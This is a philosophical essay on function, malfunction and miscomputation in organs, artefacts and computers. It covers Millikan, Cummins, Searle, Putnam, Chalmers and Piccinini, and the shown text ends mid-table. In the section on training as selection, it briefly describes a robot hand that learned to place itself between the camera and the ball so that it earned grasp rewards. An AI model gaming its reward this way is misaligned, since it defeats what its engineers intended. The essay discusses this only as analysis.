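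On a designer-based account, a device's function is what its designers made it to do, and on a user-based account it is what its users do with it. These usually agree, but some rock guitarists have slit the paper cones of their loudspeakers because they liked the rasping sound. The designers wanted a clean sound, so a slit speaker is broken by their standard but works by the guitarist's. If a technician fits a new cone, the speaker will stop doing what she needs it to do. Examining the cone can't settle which standard is right.

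The designer-based account works well for things that nobody has used yet, such as a safety valve that is faulty while still in its box. It also explains why the coin is not a screwdriver. It works badly when people have settled on a new use, as with aspirin, which chemists developed to relieve pain and which many people now take to prevent blood clots. A batch that relieved pain but did not affect clotting would be useless to them. A purely user-based account wrongly counts every disappointed use as a malfunction, so that a banana that fails to turn a screw would be a broken screwdriver.

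Seumas Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, uses a story about Robinson Crusoe to distinguish intentions from opinions. Crusoe builds a device for opening coconuts but has become so gloomy that he believes it can't work. Man Friday opens coconuts with it, but a drug makes him believe that he never succeeds. The device is a working coconut opener, though nobody thinks it is. This challenges Searle's claim that a thing must seem to someone to be a screwdriver in order to be one. Crusoe's and Friday's intentions determine what the device is supposed to do, but their beliefs about whether it does so are wrong.

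### What hearts did in the past

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that doesn't mention anybody's purposes. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump and thump, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a by-product. If he is correct, we don't need to value survival to say which of the heart's effects is its function.

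Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effects account, under which a part's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why such parts exist now. Peppered moths in northern England are a standard example of selection. Before 1850, 99 per cent of the moths near Manchester had pale wings, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered tree trunks. Factory soot then killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, and by the end of the century 99 per cent of the moths had dark wings. Dark wings became common because they hid the moths, so on this account their function is to hide moths.

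This seems to be what a theory of malfunction needs. A diseased heart can't pump, but it exists because its ancestors did. It therefore still has the function of pumping and fails to perform it, whether or not anyone observes it. Searle's safety valve has no ancestors in this sense if it is the first of its kind, but Millikan allows for "derived" functions, which a new thing gets from the function of whatever produced it. A designer's brain evolved partly to get things done by making tools, so on this view the valve's function ultimately comes from natural selection, through the designer. Searle reverses this order, holding that minds give hearts their functions.

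Justin Garson, a defender of selected effects, thinks that derived functions work but are ad hoc. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* quotes his complaint that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that don't reproduce and then grants them functions "of a lesser rank".

Searle has three objections to accounts of this kind. One is that his heart would still have the function of pumping blood even if Darwin turned out to be wrong. This is hard to deny if "function" has its ordinary meaning, but Millikan wants a theoretical definition of whatever lies behind our talk of purposes, not a definition of the ordinary word. Searle concedes that she may introduce any technical term she likes. His objection is a bigger problem for Neander, who presents her account as an analysis of the concept biologists use.

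He also objects that colds would have the function of spreading cold germs, since colds wouldn't exist if they didn't spread them. A defender can reply that sneezing does have this function for the virus, though not for the patient, which sounds like ordinary biology.

The remaining objection is that a history of causes can explain why hearts exist now, but not why this heart *ought* to pump. Selection does give us a reason to compare a heart with past hearts that pumped, because their pumping explains why it exists. Stabler's defence of computing lacked such a reason, since nothing about a real pendulum makes a frictionless one the right comparison. Millikan thinks that having a purpose is just having this kind of history. Searle thinks that the history only picks out one effect as important in the past, and that we add the "ought" ourselves. A vet may not need to settle this disagreement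 to tell sick cows from healthy ones by Millikan's standard, but whether error would exist in a world without minds depends on it.

Selected-effects theorists also have to accept the strange conclusion that an organ formed by chance has no function. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that forms by chance in a swamp and is physically identical to a living man. Swampman's heart pumps, but on their theory it has no function and can never malfunction, because Swampman has no ancestors. Kripke said much the same about a calculator that came together by chance. Ramana, a participant in the online discussion *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, rejects this conclusion because such a heart still pumps, and a theory on which it has no function leaves out the reason for caring about functions in the first place.

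### Functions without history

Ramana's complaint fits better with the theory of Robert Cummins. For Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to circulate nutrients, and so does the pumping of Swampman's heart. William Harvey worked out how the heart circulates blood two centuries before Darwin, so it must be possible to find functions without knowing about evolution. In an abstract in the University of Geneva's *Ground in Biology* (2015), Lorenzo Casini and Marcel Weber trace the dispute to different readings of the question of what justifies us in giving a part a function. Followers of Wright, unlike Cummins, take the question to be about why the part exists.

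But bodies have many capacities. A thumping heart contributes to the body's capacity to be examined with a stethoscope, so thumping is its function with respect to that capacity. According to Weber, this is why Cummins accepted that functions depend on interests. The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver goes further and defends a perspectival view, on which an investigator's choice of what to explain determines where a mechanism begins and ends and what its parts are for. A toxicologist who wants to know how a poison stops the heart could describe the heart's electrical signals as part of the mechanism of poisoning, even though she doesn't value that outcome. Once she has chosen what to explain, she can find out by experiment which parts contribute. Craver and Searle both make functions depend on someone's concerns, which for Craver are scientists' questions and for Searle the value people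 place on life. *Function, Functional Status, and the Primacy of the Collective* (Schyfter, 2014) defends a view still closer to Searle's, on which biological functions rest on collective agreement.

Causal-role functions do not explain malfunction, with or without Craver's addition. A stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation, so if its function is what it contributes, it has no such function and cannot fail to perform it. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a recent account on which functions are contributions that a *type* of trait regularly makes to an organism's goals, so an individual heart could fall short of what hearts regularly do. That works while most hearts are healthy. If an epidemic damaged nearly all of them, it is less clear that hearts would still regularly pump well, though we would want to say that nearly all of them were malfunctioning.

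Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno try to define functions without appealing to history or interests. On their organisational account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, keeps alive the body that sustains it. Nobody has to choose which capacity to explain, because functions depend on what keeps the system going. Thumping is not a function, because the body would last just as long with a silent heart. A candle flame maintains itself in a simpler way, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it has no distinct parts with different roles and so, for these philosophers, no functions. Cooper (2017), in *Two directions for teleology*, reports that more and more biologists tie functions to the organisation of systems, and asks whether naturalists can accept the kind of purpose this implies.

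Sperm are a difficult case for the organisational account, since they do nothing to maintain the man who produces them. Chen describes a dispute in which Craig Delancey wanted separate accounts for such functions, while Mossio and his colleagues defended a single one. Computers are even more difficult, because a laptop does not build or repair the chips that keep it running. People do that, for their own reasons. On an organisational account, the laptop's adder may therefore have a function in an office or a factory, but not in the laptop by itself.

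### Can selected functions fail?

Defenders of selected-effects theories regard the ability to explain malfunction as the theories' main advantage over these rivals. Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that selected-effects theories can't explain it either. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, sets out Davies's argument in detail.

In the moth example, "wing colour" covers the wings of every moth, but "dark wings" covers only the variant that did well on sooty trees. When a theorist says that ancestral wings became common because they hid moths, she must mean the dark ones, because the pale ones didn't hide anything. If she means the same kind of thing when she says that today's wings exist as a result, then today's wings belong to that kind only if they are dark too. Similarly, selection favoured hearts that could pump, so the category consists of hearts that can pump. A heart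 that can't pump is not in the category, so it doesn't have the function and cannot malfunction.

She could avoid this by meaning wing colour in general throughout, but then the account would also cover the pale moths. Their wings would be for hiding moths on soot, and would be defective, when pale wings are a different variant that did less well. Davies concludes that the account gives the wrong answer either way.

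Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument does not apply to most heart disease, because a heart that pumped for sixty years did have the capacity that selection favoured. Davies assumes that a heart leaves the category when it loses that capacity, but Sullivan-Bissett finds no argument for this. A selected-effects theorist can say that a heart belongs to the category as long as it was able to pump at the start.

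Hearts that are malformed from birth are harder to explain, so she changes the theory to cover them. She proposes that an organ counts as a heart only if it has the right ancestry and its structure falls within a certain range. Roughly, the genes that built hearts in the past must have built this one in nearly the same way. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000. A mutation in a single gene, TBX5, often leaves a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart pumps less well, but its structure is close enough for it to count as a heart, so it can malfunction. A shapeless lump of tissue with the right ancestry does not have the function of pumping, because it lacks the structure. Swampman's heart does not have that function either, because it lacks the ancestry.

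The weak point is the phrase "close enough". Sullivan-Bissett describes the range as what we would consider a reasonable attempt at a heart, and admits that this is a metaphor, since natural selection doesn't attempt anything. She thinks the vagueness is in our language and that selection fixes the range in each case. That may be true of organs that did well enough to leave descendants. It is harder to see how selection could fix the point at which a very bad heart becomes a lump. If people have to draw that line, observers still have a small part in deciding what can malfunction, though this doesn't affect most cases. Davies's argument seems to require that we define the category better, not that we give up the concept of malfunction.

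Millikan now thinks that true malfunction is rare, because most things that fail to perform their function are in good order but in the wrong conditions. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, and usually there is nothing wrong with them. The same distinction is useful for machines. A calculator in extreme cold may show nothing although every part is sound, and this failure is due to the cold rather than a malfunction.

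### Whether training is a kind of selection

Engineers choose a measure of success for a neural network and leave its inner workings to an algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings, or weights, to improve its score. The network learns from examples with the right answers attached (supervised learning) or from rewards for what its outputs bring about (reinforcement learning). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who explain representation by function usually mean what a thing was selected for, by natural selection "or by some other similar process". If training is similar enough to natural selection, parts of a network have functions that nobody gave them individually.

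Several philosophers have argued that if training preserved an internal state because it carried information about the world, then carrying that information is the state's function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which opposes this view, attributes it to Patrick Butlin, to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, and to Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein. Others explain what a state in a frog's brain represents in the same way. A talk abstract from Umeå University, *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, extends the approach to Word2Vec, a 2013 program that turns words into lists of numbers.

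Unlike evolution, training usually involves no population in which successful networks leave more copies. The algorithm works on a single network, and it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score before making the change. But Wright's definition, which doesn't refer to populations or copies, requires that a thing be there because of what it does. A circuit that lowered the error early in training may well survive later adjustments for that reason. David Papineau counts ordinary learning as a selection process that gives beliefs functions. Someone who accepts this about a person's learning needs a special reason to deny it about a network's.

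A more interesting difference is that people choose the measure of success, which makes training more like breeding sheepdogs than like evolution in the wild. Even so, the function a network acquires in training can differ from the one its engineers intended. Suppose engineers want a robot hand to pick up a ball, and reward it whenever a camera image looks like a grasp. The network learns to hold the hand between the camera and the ball. The robot is failing to do what the engineers intended, but it is working perfectly by the standard of its training, because producing images that look like a grasp earned the rewards that shaped its behaviour. The engineers chose the reward, but their intentions don't change which behaviour it reinforced.

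The kind of training may matter too. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. Both teach a system to fit its outputs to its inputs, but only reinforcement learning teaches it to exploit the effects of its outputs on what it encounters next. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that the approach carries over to language models. He argues that it became credible when applied to animals that had no language and that selection shaped for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language. This seems a better objection to claims about what their states represent than to the claim that the states have functions, since producing adequate language could also be a function.

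*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a rival source of functions. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word. Clint Hurshman had argued that this can't work for the parts of a network, since engineers don't know what the parts do and so can't intend them to do it. The paper responds with the example of Roman harbour concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose. In the same way, a part of a network has a function if it contributes to what people want from the whole, and it malfunctions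 if it fails to contribute.

This suits engineers, who usually examine a network to find out why it does well or badly at the task they have now given it. If someone filled a network with random weights that happened to match those of a trained one, its parts would have no functions on the selected-effects account, however well it worked. But they would acquire deployment functions as soon as someone put the network to use.

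But deployment functions bring back the problem of the guitarist's loudspeaker. A company deploys its chatbot to answer factual questions, and a customer uses it to write convincing reviews of restaurants he has never visited. Since design, deployment and use are each enough to give a thing a function, the chatbot has both functions. A part that keeps the chatbot's sentences true is working properly for the company, but if it spoils the reviews, it is malfunctioning for the customer.

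## Whether computation is found in a machine or assigned to it

A part of a computer can malfunction only if it has a function, which is usually to help carry out some computation. Kripke doubted that the physical facts determine which program a machine is *supposed* to run. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1990 questioned whether those facts even determine which program it *does* run. If a machine implements a program only because someone describes it that way, then the claim that it computed the wrong sum is observer-relative, whatever the machine's purpose.

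### Searle's argument from syntax

Searle's best-known argument about computers, the Chinese Room of 1980, took it for granted that machines manipulate symbols and denied that this gives the symbols any meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he said he should not have taken even that for granted. His newer argument concerns syntax, the features of symbols that rules can respond to without regard to meaning, such as whether a digit is a 0 or a 1. It runs roughly as follows:

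1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols according to their syntax.
2. Every symbol is a physical thing or event, but physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol", so syntax is not a physical property.
3. Therefore nobody discovers computation in the physics of a thing. People assign it, by treating physical states as symbols.
4. Therefore nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a digital computer.

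Searle supports the second premise by pointing to the variety of things that can serve as symbols. Engineers can let 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits, but they could also build logic gates out of cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors can be made of different materials too, but they have to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody says you can make one out of pigeons, as people do say about computers. Searle allows that we might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a running text editor. He compares this to finding a natural object shaped like a chair, which functions as a chair only when somebody uses it as one.

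The step from the second premise to the third is open to doubt. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott (1996) objects that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three senses. Sometimes it means that physics defines a property, sometimes that the physical facts determine the property, and most often that the property is real rather than "as if". A property can be intrinsic in one of these senses but not another. Physics has no definition of a traffic jam, but a jam is real, and the positions and speeds of the cars determine whether there is one. Showing that physics does not define symbols is therefore not enough to show that observers create them.

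The genetic code may be a case of syntax without an observer. Groups of three DNA letters specify the amino acids from which cells build proteins. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, uses this relation to argue that syntactic properties can be high-level features of physical interactions that are not themselves syntactic. The code also seems to give "same symbol" a physical meaning, because GAA and GAG differ chemically but cells add the same amino acid for both. Searle could reply that this is only chemistry and that the word "symbol" adds nothing to it. But his second premise depends on there being no physical basis for the sameness, which makes that reply harder to accept.

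### The little man and the powers of programs

Searle expects his opponents to look for an interpreter inside the system. He calls this the homunculus fallacy, after the imaginary little man in the head who reads the brain's symbols. Dennett had answered that one can replace a clever homunculus with a team of stupider ones, and repeat this until none is left. For example, a machine that multiplies six by eight might add six to itself seven times. To do this it converts the numbers to binary, and at the lowest level it only prints zeros and erases ones. Searle replies that somebody still has to treat the states at that level as zeros and ones. If nobody does, he thinks, a visual system doesn't compute the shape of an object any more than a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

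He also denies that programs have causal powers of their own. Only the hardware causes anything, and the zeros and ones "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder". He admits that this fits poorly with how people talk about computers. A user will say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. According to Searle, such explanations refer to a pattern and to the programmer's intentions behind it. They are like saying that a book begins with a passage about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*.

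Endicott points out that this claim about causal powers rests on the argument from syntax, since Searle's reason for it is that syntax is observer-relative. The argument about vi also doesn't account for what happens if someone installs emacs on the same machine. The same key will then have a different effect, whoever wrote the two programs and whatever anyone calls them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt the view that explaining an outcome means finding what would have made a difference to it. The program makes such a difference through the arrangement of the hardware's states. Searle is right that labelling those states as zeros and ones has no additional causal effect.

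### A rock that runs a program

Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. But he held that his main argument would still stand, because syntax would remain observer-relative.

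Putnam worked out the more startling claim in detail in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His proof concerns finite automata that take no input and move from state to state by fixed rules. Suppose one of them alternates between two states, A and B, and somebody watches a rock for four minutes. Signals from the rock's surroundings keep changing, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If its states in successive minutes are s1, s2, s3 and s4, we can define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".

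| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B |

Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, s1, s2, s3 and s4, and a program requires the sequence A, B, A, B. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock has gone through that sequence. If we instead define A as "s1 or s4", B as s2 and C as s3, the same rock has gone through A, B, C, A. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. If he is right, running the right program can't be what gives something a mind, unless rocks have minds too.

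Whoever draws up the definitions fits them to the states the rock passes through, so the rock can't run the program incorrectly. If a calculator counted as adding because its states were defined in the same way, it could never give a wrong sum.

### What would have happened otherwise

Many people first object that "s1 or s3" is not a proper state. David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), does not rely on this, because he doubts that an objective line between natural and unnatural states would exclude such cases. Lewis, who thought that adding was more natural than quadding, would presumably disagree. Chalmers objects instead that Putnam considers only what the rock did. A system implements an automaton only if its physical states map onto the automaton's states so that, for *every* rule "P leads to Q", if the system were in a state that maps onto P,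 this would cause it to enter a state that maps onto Q.

The rock fails to implement the program for two reasons. A slightly different environment might have pushed it out of s1 into some state that is neither A nor B, so its transitions are not reliable. And if the program also has rules for states C and D, which this run never reaches, nothing about the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has reproduced only what Chalmers calls a trace, the record of a single run.

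Unusually for a critic, Chalmers then repairs the argument he is attacking. Give the rock a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays at whatever setting it has. The program alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
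| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1 throughout, the rock never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D, as the rules require. A clock with endlessly many states covers what happens after the last column. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this kind. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

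Requiring an automaton to take input makes it harder for a rock to count as implementing it, but the requirement is still too weak. Putnam conceded that a system must produce the right outputs for its inputs, but claimed that any system which does this implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside. With a dial and a record of its past inputs, such a system can meet the counterfactual demands here too. Suppose one device outputs 0 for every number, while a second tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers accepts the very odd consequence that the first device, given a dial and a record of its inputs, implements the second device's automaton.

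Chalmers's remedy is to give states an internal structure. In his "combinatorial state automaton", a state is a list of values, like the contents of the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each item on the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and changing one region while leaving the others alone must have the effects that the rules specify. A fake implementation could achieve this only if every region contained a record of every other region's past. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long. No rock keeps such records, but Chalmers admits that a system that did is logically possible and that his definition ought to exclude it. He also thinks that the demand for separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move items around in memory.

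Endicott mentions another reply to Searle. It grants that a wall has the *capacity* to implement many programs, in the sense that its states have a matching structure, but holds that the wall actually implements a program only if a physical store of the program interacts causally with the rest of the device. This excludes the wall, which contains no copy of WordStar. It would also exclude the 8-bit adder, which has no stored program and adds because of how its gates connect, so it can't be a complete account of implementation. Endicott's point that we should look at parts with dispositions to interact over time, and not at a momentary slice of the wall, excludes the wall but not the adder.

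Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that counterfactuals matter and argues for a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited period. He is concerned with consciousness, where it is puzzling how states that a brain never enters could affect what its owner feels. Error is different, since someone who says that a calculator displayed 125 for 68 + 57 because it adds is also making a claim about what it would display for other sums.

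Trained neural networks offer a more realistic test, because researchers can change any part of them and no engineer chose what each part would do. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, either sameness or difference. It might compare the first two objects, then the second two, then the two results. To test this, researchers can take whatever seems to hold the result of one comparison, give it the value it would have had for another input, and check whether the final answer changes as it would in the three-step circuit. No group of neurons corresponded directly to a comparison, but the researchers found the circuit's structure once they rotated the coordinates in which they described a layer's activity.

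Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a claim like this depends on which redescriptions are allowed. Rotations are a modest kind of redescription, but if any redescription were allowed, the network would count as performing too many computations. People choose which redescriptions to allow, but the network can still fail the test once they have chosen.

### One gate, two functions

Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes OR.

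| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Philosophers still argue from this example. In a discussion of work by Spencer and colleagues, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) infers from the example that what a logical system computes always depends on an observer's mapping.

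The replies to Putnam don't settle which function the gate computes. "High" names a single physical condition, not a list of unrelated moments. The table covers what the gate would do with every input, including those nobody tries, and an engineer can vary each wire separately. Schweizer observes in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that switching the labels changes none of the device's causal or counterfactual features. Both functions therefore meet Chalmers's conditions, and he can only say that the gate implements both.

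The adder that returned 44 for 200 and 100 behaves in a similar way, with a stranger result:

```
            high = 1             high = 0
  input     11001000  = 200      00110111  =  55
  input     01100100  = 100      10011011  = 155
  output    00101100  =  44      11010011  = 211
```

The machine adds two numbers modulo 256 under the usual convention. Under the opposite convention, it adds the two numbers and then adds 1, modulo 256, for all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

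Relabelling has limits. Schweizer (2012), in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, reports Ned Block's point that one can reinterpret an OR gate as an AND gate but not as an exclusive-OR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. As the table shows, the OR gate gives one output for three combinations of inputs and the other output for the fourth. Exclusive OR divides the four combinations two and two, and swapping the names of the voltages can't turn one division into the other.

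Schweizer answers that Block has already described the device in terms of two kinds of voltage, and that a more basic description might allow other readings. In an example of this from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a device distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. With high counted as 1 and low as 0, the device computes AND if middle counts as 0 and OR if middle counts as 1.

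Schweizer concludes that when a device has two interpretations, there is no fact about which computation it is "really" performing. That is true if "really" means "exclusively", but it doesn't follow that an observer makes either description true. Chalmers finds it unremarkable that one system implements several automata, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise holds that labels can depend on the observer when the causal structure they apply to does not.

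The two ways of labelling the AND/OR gate agree about every error, as long as the intended function changes with the labels. If a fault makes the output high when only one input is high, the gate has failed both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. The labelling matters when it changes but the intended function stays the same. For example, if a buyer orders AND gates for a circuit in which high means 0, the gates will give wrong answers even though they have no fault.

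### Settling the labels from inside or outside

Mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's define a computer by its function and classify its states by how the machine's own parts distinguish them. This handles Shagrir's device well. If the next component switches on at any voltage above low, it responds to middle and high in the same way, and the device works as an OR gate in that circuit. A mechanist can treat AND under one convention and OR under the opposite convention as two names for the same pattern of voltages. But then he can't say that a chip computes x + y rather than x + y + 1, a difference that matters to people who use calculators. His account is also open to every dispute about what gives a mechanism its function.

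Others have tried to determine which computation a machine performs from what its states represent. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Schweizer objects that a person can carry out a Turing machine's instructions without knowing what the symbols mean, so the mathematical theory of computation needs no representations. He adds that philosophers understand representation less well than computation. His first objection shows that one can describe symbol manipulation without giving the symbols a meaning, but not that one can say which numbers a machine is adding without doing so.

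A machine's surroundings might supply the meaning. In a bank vault, for example, turning each of two keys could make one of the gate's inputs high, and a high output could open the door. It then seems natural to say that the gate computes AND, because the door opens only if both keys are turned. One could also say that it computes OR, because the door stays shut if at least one key is unturned. Both descriptions state the same fact about the vault, so the choice between them looks harmless.

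The adder is a better case for appealing to the surroundings, because its possible interpretations differ in what they imply about the world. The same pattern might correspond to 200 people in a turnstile and to 56 degrees below zero in a thermometer. Geiger and colleagues describe how internal states could then get their content from the inputs. If the inputs to their circuit stand for faces, and the network produces its answer using an internal state that depends on whether two faces match, that state plausibly stands for their matching. They set aside the question of how the inputs came to stand for faces.

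### What Schweizer thinks observer-relativity leaves alone

Schweizer happily accepts Searle's conclusion. He defends the simplest account of implementation, on which a system performs a computation if one can map its states onto the computation's states in the right order. He thinks causal conditions are too strict, because someone can work through a Turing machine's steps with a pencil, adding 2 and 1, although none of the sketches on the paper causes the next. Chalmers can reply that the sketches do affect one another through the person, who would have drawn the next sketch differently if the previous one had been different.

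Schweizer finds counterfactual conditions arbitrary because no physical machine meets them all. A six-digit calculator can't add a million to a million, and he asks how many sums it would have to get right to count as an adder. This is a good objection to the claim that a calculator implements an unlimited Turing machine. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a machine implements a finite automaton, since a working 8-bit adder gives the sum modulo 256 for every pair of inputs it can accept.

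Like Searle, Schweizer does not think observer-relative features are matters of opinion. He contrasts computers with kidneys, which he thinks are observer-independent because an organ is a kidney if it does certain things to blood, and blood needs no interpreting. A computer's inputs are symbols, and somebody has to treat them as symbols.

Schweizer is mainly interested in psychology. Suppose that scientists mapped a computational theory onto the brain in a way that respected what neuroscience had found about causes in the brain, and used the mapping to predict both new behaviour and new brain states. He thinks the objection that computation is not intrinsic to the brain would then "fade into irrelevance". A bucket of water might also have a mapping, but somebody would have to construct it from the answer, and nobody would ever learn anything new from it. He thinks observer-relativity does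 rule out the idea that implementing the right program is enough by itself to produce a mind or conscious experience.

On malfunction, Schweizer is closer to Kripke. If someone sets a running desktop computer on fire, the hardware still obeys the laws of physics, but it soon fails to implement Microsoft Word. Schweizer says this failure exists only relative to the interpretation that people had intended for the machine. Here he seems to conflate the fact that the burning machine no longer responds to keys as it did with the claim that it *ought* to have kept doing so. Only the first is a causal fact, and Chalmers's conditions would capture it.

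### The parts of "this machine adds"

For the adder in a turnstile, the claim that it adds, or adds wrongly, divides as follows:

| Claim | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| The output voltages depend in a fixed way on the input voltages, for tried and untried inputs | Causes |
| Each stage can pass a signal that changes the output of the next | Causes |
| Two ranges of voltage serve as two different digits | Causes, once it is settled which components belong to the machine |
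| 11001000 stands for 200, not 55 or −56 | A labelling, which may come from people or from the surroundings |
| 44 is the wrong answer | A labelling and a standard of correctness |

Someone other than the present observer may have done the labelling. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, holds that devices literally compute, but that they are digital computers because someone has assigned labels to their internal states. If the turnstile's designers did this years ago, a visitor who reads the patterns the other way round is misreading them. At least for designed machines, this seems to state what is right in Searle's argument better than his own remark about the eye of the beholder.

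Even a complete set of labels does not settle whether a machine has made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the three-step circuit except on one pair of inputs, which it treats as the same although they differ. Strictly, the network perfectly implements a slightly different circuit that has this answer built in. Calling the answer a mistake means preferring the three-step circuit, even though it fits the network less well. They suggest that this might be reasonable if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if the three-step circuit, which is simpler, predicts better.

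## Whether a working machine can compute wrongly

If every machine, like the network with one odd answer, perfectly implements some circuit, then no machine ever computes wrongly. Some philosophers accept this and deny that miscomputation exists.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, holds that a good account of physical computing must explain how miscomputation is possible. (It should also make it a matter of fact which computations a machine performs, and it should count calculators as computing but not planets or stomachs.) His reason comes from engineering. People who design and use computers spend much of their effort on preventing miscomputations, and a theory that has no place for them can't make sense of that effort. He defines the notion as follows:

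```
Machine m miscomputes on input i  if and only if

    m is computing function f on i,
    f(i) = o1,
    m outputs o2,  and  o2 is not o1.
```

A calculator that displays 126 when adding 68 and 57 fits this definition, which does not mention what the digits stand for. A machine can put a list in the wrong order whatever the items mean, and a painting can misrepresent its subject without computing anything. *The Importance of Miscomputation*, a blog post defending the same account, adds that a machine can compute correctly with false data and can reach a true result by computing wrongly. It also argues that the simplest theory of implementation can hardly allow for miscomputation, since one can map some computation onto the states of a machine however badly the machine is damaged.

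The definition's first condition is the difficult one because it raises Kripke's question of what makes it true that the calculator was adding. Piccinini answers that a computing mechanism has the function of turning strings of digits (physical states such as voltages) into other strings according to a rule. A machine can have this function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart can fail to pump. In 2007 he took no position on what gives hearts or machines their functions.

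### Five ways to open a vault with one key

Piccinini's first list of miscomputations included failed logic gates and batteries, clocks that run too fast for the circuit, programming errors, accumulated rounding errors, and programs that freeze because the computer has run out of memory. Dewhurst reports that Piccinini, in his 2015 book, distinguished five kinds according to the standard that the machine fails to meet.

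The bank vault whose gate receives one input from each of two keys can illustrate all five. Suppose two managers hold the keys, and the door should open only when both have turned them. The lock also runs a small program that can switch it to one-key mode during working hours. One night the door opens when only one key is turned.

| Miscomputation relative to | What happened |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | The designer wanted a two-key lock but drew a gate that needs only one key |
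| The designer's blueprint | The drawing was right, but the factory fitted the wrong gate |
| What the factory actually built | The factory fitted the right gate, but the gate later changed |
| The programming | The programmer mistyped the hours, so the program chose one-key mode at night |
| The use | An employee selected one-key mode when she meant to select the other |

The kinds overlap, because a gate that has changed since it left the factory also departs from the drawing and the designer's intentions. If the drawing itself was wrong, however, the lock matches the drawing perfectly but doesn't do what the designer intended. So "the lock made an error" is incomplete until somebody specifies the standard, although the standard may be obvious to everyone at the bank.

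### Errors at each level of design

In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify errors by the stage of design or implementation at which they arise. They argue that what philosophers of technology usually call malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. Following Turing, they distinguish operational malfunctions, in which the physical machine fails to work as built, from design errors, which they attribute to the people who produced the system.

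*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) illustrates the levels with a short C program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The program returns 1 if its input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number below it.

| Level | What people decide or make there | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
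| Specification | The program should give the factorial of an integer | The task is impossible or badly defined |
| Function | It takes integers to integers | It is defined for all real numbers instead |
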